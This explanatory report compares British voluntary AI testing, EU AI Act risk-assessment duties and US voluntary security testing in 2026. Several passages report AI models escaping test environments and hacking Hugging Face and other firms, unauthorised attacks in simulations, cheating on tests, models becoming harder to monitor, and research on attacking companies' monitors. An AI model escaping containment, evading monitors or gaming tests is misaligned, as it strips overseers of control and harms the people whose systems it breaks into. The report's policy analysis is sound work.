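The institute gave its most direct advice to date in a four-page letter to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. The letter was dated 29 November 2026, and No 10 published it the next day at Burnham's request. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) described a feedback loop in which companies use their models to help build the next ones. They wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". Though "highly uncertain", they believed that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They added that present safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".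 These passages appear in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Part of the evidence came from the institute's own tests of how long a cyber task models can complete alone. That length at first doubled every eight months, according to Woollacott (2026) in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, but Narayan reported a doubling time of five months to Parliament in September. The figures are good evidence that models are getting better at hacking, and faster than before. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI will soon do research without people, which is a different kind of work.

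The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, reports that AI agents at the companies already write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The primer gives reasons why progress might slow down as well as speed up. It also warns that if AI research accelerates, new abilities may arrive faster than anyone can measure them, assess the risks and test safeguards. An institute that needs weeks with each model would then fall behind.

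Burnham used firmer language than the directors, telling MPs on the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other committees, that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He also said there had been more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, a figure that Woollacott attributes to reports made to the NCSC. These reports usefully add evidence of what attackers actually do to the institute's measurements of what models can do. Better detection may again explain part of the rise, particularly after the attack that month on the Department for Work and Pensions, but this kind of evidence of real harm was missing a year earlier.

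The government's response stayed within the voluntary model. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also made the institute's expertise available to other countries, set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and said the institute would publish proposals for international standards. The Budget had added £500 million, to be shared between frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

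### What the institute cannot do

The institute is not a regulator. It can't require a developer to hand over a model, answer questions, report an incident or repair a weakness, and it can't fine anyone. If its testers conclude that a model is dangerous, they can tell the developer, ministers and the public, but they can't stop or delay the release. They also have no right to examine a model that a company keeps for its own use, which matters more as companies delegate their research to unreleased systems.

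*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) is broadly favourable to the institute but points out that its access depends on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. Access stopped in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked American developers to hold new models back from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them, and resumed after 17 days. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

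Testers can study open-weight models without anyone's permission. In mid-2026 the institute found that the best of these models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If every developer of closed models refused access, British testers could still study roughly comparable abilities within a year, but they would lose the chance to get weaknesses in closed models fixed before launch.

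The institute's position inside government is also less secure than its reputation suggests, because no founding statute protects its remit. A minister can redirect it by announcement, as Kyle did. Parliament has little control over it either. On 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that a request to meet the institute, made almost two months earlier, had been confirmed only that week. The delay may have been due only to summer disorganisation during a change of government, but a regulator legally required to report to Parliament would have found it harder to keep MPs waiting.

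### The case for the British model

Speed is the easiest advantage to demonstrate. The institute was testing unreleased models within about three months of its launch. Legislation can be slower. The government announced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in July 2024 and was still promising to pass it at the end of November 2026, although the need for it is not especially controversial. The institute can also change its tests as models change. Its first published tests, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological knowledge, the abilities of agents and the strength of safeguards. Two years later its staff were checking whether agents could break out of their isolated test environments and whether models cheated in the tests. A law that fixed the list of tests in 2024 would have left these out, though Parliament could avoid that by letting a regulator decide the list.

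Britain's approach has also brought scarce expertise into government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with recruiting top technical talent for less than the private sector pays. Researchers get early access to the most advanced models and a chance to influence national policy, and many would probably find a job checking companies' paperwork less attractive. A government that began with a statute and no staff would have had to recruit these people before it could enforce anything. The institute's researchers also built Inspect, a free testing framework that several other national institutes and independent evaluators in the United States use.

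Trust is harder to measure, but it may be the most valuable of these advantages. Companies have let the institute examine things that a legal duty to submit finished models would not cover. In July 2026 its staff reported early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI systems. A company that expected a fine for every weakness would have reason to involve lawyers and volunteer as little as possible. Aviation regulators have long accepted this reasoning, and several let pilots report their own mistakes without punishment. They also carry out compulsory inspections, so the comparison supports confidential cooperation but does not show that it is enough.

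The institute depends on AI companies' goodwill for access, but its published work suggests that it doesn't always go easy on them. In September 2026, shortly before or after it lost access to new OpenAI models, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It also published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during its own testing. Outsiders can't know whether the institute has ever softened or held back a finding to protect a relationship.

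Defenders of the voluntary model can also argue that it leaves most later options open. If Parliament decides to make testing compulsory, Britain will already have experienced testers, working tools and three years of results to help it write the rules. Critics can accept this and still ask why testers should need developers' permission, since an institute could keep its scientists and its confidential conversations with developers while gaining a legal right of access as a last resort.

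## How the European Union makes risk assessment a legal duty

The European Union has a legal right of access to AI models, which Britain's institute lacks. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires any company that offers one of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess the model's risks, reduce them and be able to prove that it did. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents and test the model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. These rules apply to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese companies.

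However, a developer that has met its duties under the Act can release a model without a regulator's approval, which a drug company needs before it can sell a medicine. The system therefore depends on how well developers assess their own models and on whether the AI Office would notice a poor assessment.

### Which models the duty covers

Most of the Act regulates systems with a particular use, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed many of those rules. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and its heaviest duties apply only to a "model with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from a model's wide reach, or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental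 rights or society that can spread through the many products built on the model.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended to July 2026, places a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Commission can also add a model by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.

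A rule of thumb from machine learning research gives a rough figure for any ordinary language model. Training computation is about 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words and word-pieces it learns from. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model reads a token, and in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the sum is:

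6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is 3.6 times the threshold. The example is close to the largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, released in July 2024, so a model can be well over the threshold and still be far behind the most advanced models. A developer using the same training text would stay under the threshold with a model of fewer than about 111 billion parameters.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. A training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros at the time. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data. The Commission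 also mentions the results of capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's access to tools.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice may be due before the model is finished. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the model stays in the class unless the developer proves this to the Commission. If a developer sends no notice, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk once it finds out. The developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months if it has new reasons.

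### What developers must do

*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, lists four duties. The developer must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies. It must also protect the model and the physical infrastructure that holds it against intruders.

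These duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers of models already on the market on that date have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 55 is short and general. Legislators left it to a code of practice and, eventually, to European technical standards to specify which tests a developer should run and how much risk is too much.

### The Code of Practice

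The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code and published it in July 2025 after nine months of work. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, the chairs of the safety and security chapter call the Code a voluntary tool and the chapter "a way of complying" with the Act, so developers may comply in other ways.

The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess. A model may help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or help them carry out cyber attacks. It may also enable large-scale manipulation of people, or people may lose control of it. Signatories must also look for systemic risks that the Code doesn't name.

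A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, which is meant to ensure that systemic risks are "acceptable", according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the commitments. In it, the developer defines levels of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and describes the safeguards required at each level. The developer then assesses each model, and capability evaluations are only one part of that assessment. For cyber attacks, a developer would gather what is known about attackers and their targets, test how far the model can get into a simulated network, and work out how someone could use that ability to cause damage. It would then estimate how likely and how severe the damage would be and compare the result with the limits in its framework, leaving a margin for error. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that they will often need methods that are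 at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out a risk.

The results go into a model report. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the AI Office should receive the report before the model goes on the market, although the Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer sends an interim version. *Transparency, copyright, security*, by the law firm Kennedys, explains that the developer must be able to demonstrate why the remaining risks are acceptable, so the report has to do more than list test scores. Such a report is close to a safety case and gives officials an argument they can check for gaps.

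The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer has two days to send a first report if its model may have caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious breach of cyber security and ten for a death.

Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. The two main exceptions are for a model at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, and for a developer that searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception may be realistic, since few organisations can test a frontier model well, but it allows developers to release models with less scrutiny when evaluators are scarce.

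Signing the Code brings a legal advantage, because developers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act until a harmonised European standard exists. The Commission can still disagree that a developer complies, but when it sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments the company made under the Code. Article 55 reserves a stronger advantage, a "presumption of conformity", for developers who follow a harmonised standard, which means regulators will assume they comply. Commentators sometimes overstate the advantage of signing. For example, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that signatories get this presumption.

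Most of the big Western developers signed the Code. The Commission's first list, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show the Commission that they meet them by other adequate means.

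### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's powers range from requesting information to removing a model from the market. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it can ask developers for the documents they must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply.

If documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can test the model itself. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. Officials can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the parameters that training produced) and the infrastructure that hosts it. They can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and for the right to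 inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. They can also tell the developer to switch off logging so that it can't see which tests they ran.

Article 93 then allows the European Commission to request measures. Before requesting measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must have tested the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". A request to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it need only be necessary and appropriate, though a court would probably expect strong evidence. A recall also has little effect on an open-weight model.

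"Request" sounds mild, but a company that ignores one risks a fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion:

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a company that, intentionally or negligently, breaks the Act's rules on these models, withholds documents or access, gives misleading answers or ignores a requested measure. It must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine.

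Because all this takes time, the implementing regulation also provides for emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. This is the closest EU law comes to a power to stop a launch. The Commission must first make a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act, so the power would be hard to use against a company that had assessed its model carefully but reached a conclusion officials disliked. The power also comes from procedural rules that the Commission wrote itself, which a developer might challenge in court.

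### The people who do the checking

The AI Office is small for a body with such powers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). AISI has far more technical staff and has no supervisory duties. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

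The Commission can make up some of the difference by appointing independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and in 2025 it put about €9 million of technical work on AI safety out to tender. The implementing regulation requires it to consider an expert's ties to developers, including any contracts over at least the previous 12 months, and whether the expert can protect confidential information. Developers may object to a particular expert. A past contract does not automatically disqualify anyone, which is sensible because so many people with the right skills have worked for a developer. The AI Office has held a workshop on this problem and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

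The AI Office can receive warnings from a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks. The panel's main power, described in the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, is to alert the office when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a systemic risk. Such a "qualified alert" can lead the Commission to designate a model that its developer never notified, or lead the AI Office to test one already on the market. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its work. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act, but officials who ignored one would find it hard to justify their decision after an accident.

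Companies that make products with someone else's model can also report suspected breaches through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened two days before the enforcement powers began. Whistleblowers have a separate confidential tool, which may prove more useful because a developer's employees are most likely to know that a model report left something out.

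### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and its officials played down the change beforehand. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, they called the AI Office's technical talks with developers over the previous year its "first tool of choice" and said the office would use its formal powers where talks were not enough.

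In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. But Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act, so his complaint may be about how late the notice came or how little the public heard.

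The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, warns in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen confirmed that the requests covered safety, cyber security and copyright but didn't name the companies.

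In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers it was time "to get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyber attacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). In November it sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

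On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that formal proceedings against the two companies could open that month over agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. The Commission was using the first of its powers and threatening to use the rest, so Regnier's statement in September that the Act was "fully enforced" was an overstatement.

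The Act may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape from testing, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer could argue that an unreleased model was outside the law when it escaped. But Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, and those words would mean very little if the Act ignored everything before release. One way to reconcile the two provisions is to hold a company responsible for how it developed any model that it later sells. On that reading, a model that a company keeps for its own staff could fall outside the Act,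 even if it is the most dangerous one the company has. The European Commission can publish its own interpretation, as it does in its guidelines for these models, but its *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative one.

### The case for a legal duty

The best argument for the European model is that it also binds companies that would rather not cooperate. Voluntary testing works with developers who care about safety or their reputation, but the public has most reason to worry about those who care about neither. Article 55 binds Meta even though the company could refuse to sign the Code of Practice. A common duty also protects careful companies from rivals that would skip the tests to save money and time.

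The EU's access to models is also more reliable than the UK's. When American developers withheld new models from AISI in September 2026, it had no right to demand them. The AI Office could demand access to any model on the EU market, and refusing could cost a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover. The office's position is weaker before a launch, since a company under pressure from Washington could release the model elsewhere first. But few companies would want to stay out of a market of about 450 million people for long.

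The Act also assigns risk assessment to the developer, who knows the most about the model. State testers usually have a few weeks with a model that its developer has been studying for months. The developer must use that knowledge, record its reasoning and answer for it if an incident later proves it wrong. AISI's agreements with companies create no comparable written record that a regulator could use against the companies. Changing the Act requires a vote of the European Parliament and the member states, so a minister can't narrow the duty by announcement.

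Enforcement so far only partly supports this case. The Commission has been able to demand an account of the summer's incidents from both companies, under threat of fines. But more than four months after OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face hack, the Commission had published no findings about it, whereas AISI had already published an investigation of the incident in its own testing.

### Developers still assess themselves

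Critics who want the Act to do more for safety object that the developer chooses the tests, runs most of them, sets the limit of acceptable risk and then judges whether its model is within it. Whether a model counts as a systemic risk also usually depends on the developer's own figure for training computation. In November 2026 three European think tanks, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter about this, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding duties rest on self-declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. They also wanted the Commission to go beyond information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market.

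Defenders can reply that nearly all regulation of complex products works this way. Aircraft makers and drug companies do much of their own testing, because no regulator could afford to repeat it all. The chance of getting caught keeps them honest. Under the AI Act, a developer that gives false answers risks a fine, and a whistleblower, an outside evaluator or the AI Office's own testers could expose it.

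The strength of that reply depends on the chance of detection. European carmakers also had a legal duty to pass emissions tests, and for years Volkswagen passed them with software that detected the test and cut pollution while it ran. The fraud emerged after researchers at West Virginia University measured exhaust fumes on ordinary roads. Nobody with the power to enforce the duty had checked independently. With 36 people in its evaluation unit, the AI Office can independently check a few models a year at most. The open letter's demand is therefore more a request for the staff and equipment that would make the Act work than a criticism of the Act.

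### Computation as a measure of danger

The other main objection is that the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, competed with some of the best American models at the time. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb puts its training at 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Training methods have improved since then, so developers can now build a more capable model with the same computation. They can also improve a model's answers after release by letting it reason for longer, which adds nothing to the training total.

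The threshold also covers models that are no longer at the frontier. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it, and the Llama 3.1 model in the worked example would still exceed it today.

Legislators knew most of this. In recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, they called the figure an initial threshold and asked for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve, along with benchmarks that measure ability more directly. Defenders add that the threshold only determines who has to do an assessment, and that the assessment itself is meant to establish the danger. Computation has advantages for that purpose. A developer knows the figure before training starts, different people will calculate roughly the same figure, and a model can't lower it by doing badly in a test. If the threshold covers a model that poses little risk, the developer only has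 to do some unnecessary work, and it can ask for an exemption.

The opposite error is more serious, because an efficient and dangerous model may appear without any notice to the Commission. The Commission can designate such a model, but somebody must first find it and show what it can do. The Act's threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026. Changing it would not solve the problem, because raising it would exempt the outdated models but miss more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. Classifying models by measured ability could deal with both errors, but the AI Office would need many more testers.

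## How the United States tests AI for national security by voluntary agreement

The American government classifies AI models by only one measured ability, their skill at cyber attacks. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, a model that does well enough in a secret test of this skill becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then let federal agencies examine it before outside partners receive it, but no federal law requires developers to submit models for testing. CAISI, the civilian centre within NIST, tests for a wider set of dangers, also by agreement.

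### The reporting duties of 2023

For almost 15 months the government had some compulsory powers. President Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies training or planning to train a very large model had to tell the Commerce Department. They also had to describe how they protected the model from theft and hand over the results of their own safety tests, including any on biological weapons, software flaws and whether the model could replicate itself.

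The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. A much lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological data. The largest Llama 3.1 model is well above the European threshold but used less than half the computation needed to reach the American one. The order required companies to report the results of any tests they ran, but it did not require them to run tests. Officials could not block a release, whatever a company reported.

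Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and started a review of everything agencies had done under the repealed order. The repeal ended the duty to report test results but left the US AI Safety Institute in place. The Commerce Department had set up the institute inside NIST, and the institute's agreements with developers were voluntary, so they did not depend on the order.

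### One centre under three names

The institute's original task, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, was to "advance the science of AI safety" and deal with the risks of advanced AI. It was not limited to particular kinds of risk. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

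Under the new mandate, the centre was to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The mandate also added the tasks of comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries and looking for backdoors and covert foreign influence in adversaries' systems. The centre became the government's main contact for AI companies that want testing or joint research. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. This last task fits badly with the others, because a finding that some kind of model is dangerous is also an argument for regulating it.

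The institute's testing changed less than its mandate did. In 2024 it and its British counterpart had already tested models for biological and cyber abilities before release, so the new mandate mostly kept some of the old priorities and dropped the rest. Both before and after the change, the body was part of NIST and needed companies' consent to test their models.

The second renaming followed an order of 29 September 2026. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump told federal agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports. He had said the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards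 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the June 2025 mandate almost word for word, with "SI" replacing "AI". The new term can mislead because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, while American government documents now use it for any AI system.

### What the centre tests

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. These memorandums of understanding gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The companies and the institute also agreed to research how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

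Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements announced on 5 May 2026, and the centre renegotiated its older ones to match Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. That is about two a month since the first agreements. Testers can evaluate one model several times, so the centre may have tested fewer than 40 models, and its total is hard to compare with the British institute's figure of over 30 models.

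Developers often give the centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, which matters because a foreign intelligence service is likely to find ways round safeguards that stop ordinary users. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Specialists from other parts of government can take part, and they give the centre regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. A company would have good reason to refuse most outsiders this access, so the agreements are evidence that voluntary testing can be fairly thorough when a company cooperates.

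The centre also tests open-weight models, mainly Chinese ones. It has evaluated GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and several DeepSeek models, including V4 Pro in April 2026. In a 2025 evaluation, it found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre has a mandate to promote American AI, so it has an interest in such a result, but anyone with the hardware can download the model and repeat the test.

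Some of the work is on methods. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for uplift studies. It has also published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, the stages at which models escaped in the summer of 2026. Under another agreement, the centre supports evaluations for the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies. A bad result could have an immediate effect because the agency can decline to buy. The think tank IFP puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and thinks it needs $84 million a year.

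### How Executive Order 14409 works

Section 3 of the order put the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA in charge of building a system for reviewing models with advanced cyber abilities. They had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build it, and they had to consult NIST.

Their first job was a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests of a model's skill at cyber attacks, with a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, but it is unclear what the phrase covers. On a strict reading, the director only sets the threshold. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) takes it to mean that the director also rules on particular models. The difference may be small in practice, because whoever controls the test and the threshold largely controls the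 result.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. It has three parts, all of them things that a developer "would be able to" do:

1. It can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If the model is covered, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the company's secrets and guard against leaks by its own staff.
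3. It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early in order to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order's text in the Federal Register counts the 30 days back from release to the partners, and public release may come weeks later. Many accounts instead describe the 30 days as a review before public release. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

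The order's main protective measure is early access to powerful models for partner organisations, which can use them to find and repair flaws in their own systems. British testers, by contrast, mostly look for weaknesses in a model so that its developer can repair them. Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. He set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, through which government and industry can check reported software flaws, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches.

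Under the last clause of section 3, nothing in the section may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, presents this as an advantage and contrasts it with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach".

### A hypothetical model goes through the process

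Suppose a company finishes training a model on 4 January 2027. It wants to give the model to selected security teams on 1 March and to the public on 30 March.

On 11 January the company asks the government whether the model is covered. The order does not specify who then runs the classified benchmark. The fact sheet describes a process "against which industry may assess their models", so company employees with security clearances might do some of it. On 25 January the director of the NSA decides that the model passes the threshold.

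Government testers can have the model from 30 January, 30 days before the partners get it on 1 March. While the testers work, the company and officials agree on the partners, perhaps a large bank, a power company and a firm that writes hospital software. Once the partners have the model, they search their own programs for flaws and send what they find to the clearinghouse, which checks that the flaws are real and stops several teams from working on the same one. By 30 March, when anybody can use the model, defenders have had a four-week head start on attackers.

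The order sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered. If the NSA took until 12 February, and the company kept to its plans, the government would have only 17 days with a model it knew to be covered. Under the 90-day draft, the company would have had to hand the model over on 1 December, before it finished training, or keep it from partners until early April.

Four weeks is also a short time to repair software. The bank could probably fix its most serious flaws, but a rural hospital has to wait for its supplier to write a patch and then for someone to install it. The order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and public release, so the company could cut the four weeks to four days.

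If the testers find on 20 February that the model can break into the control systems of power stations and that its safeguards are easy to defeat, they can tell the company and their superiors. But Section 3 gives them no power to delay the launch, and the company could have avoided the process by not asking on 11 January.

The last clause of section 3 limits what officials can do under the order, but they can still act against a developer by other means. In June 2026 the government used an export control order against Anthropic, whose frontier models were then unavailable for 19 days. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor is likely to take an invitation from the NSA seriously. De Mooy suspects that developers cooperate because they expect resisting to be worse for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advises Congress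 to consider how the government's treatment of Anthropic might affect other companies' compliance.

### The framework of August 2026

The agencies finished the framework on time. A White House official said in early August that it was complete and that talks on the next steps had begun, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The administration did not publish the framework. De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations already had early access to advanced models, with no public criteria for choosing them.

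De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, since governments have long reviewed other technologies with both civilian and military uses. But she objects that a developer can't tell when the 30 days start, whether officials may extend them or what happens when they run out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a two-week restricted release that summer without clear answers to any of these questions. She proposes a maximum period, after which the company may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons. That would suit both developers and critics of the secrecy, and the security agencies would lose little, because the details of the tests could stay classified.

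### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Executive Order 14409 addresses misuse of models by people. In the summer's incidents, models broke into computer systems without being asked, and the next federal initiative also addressed that problem. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which some reports call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which some accounts list under its parent company, SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

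The two-page document commits the companies to four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them too. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

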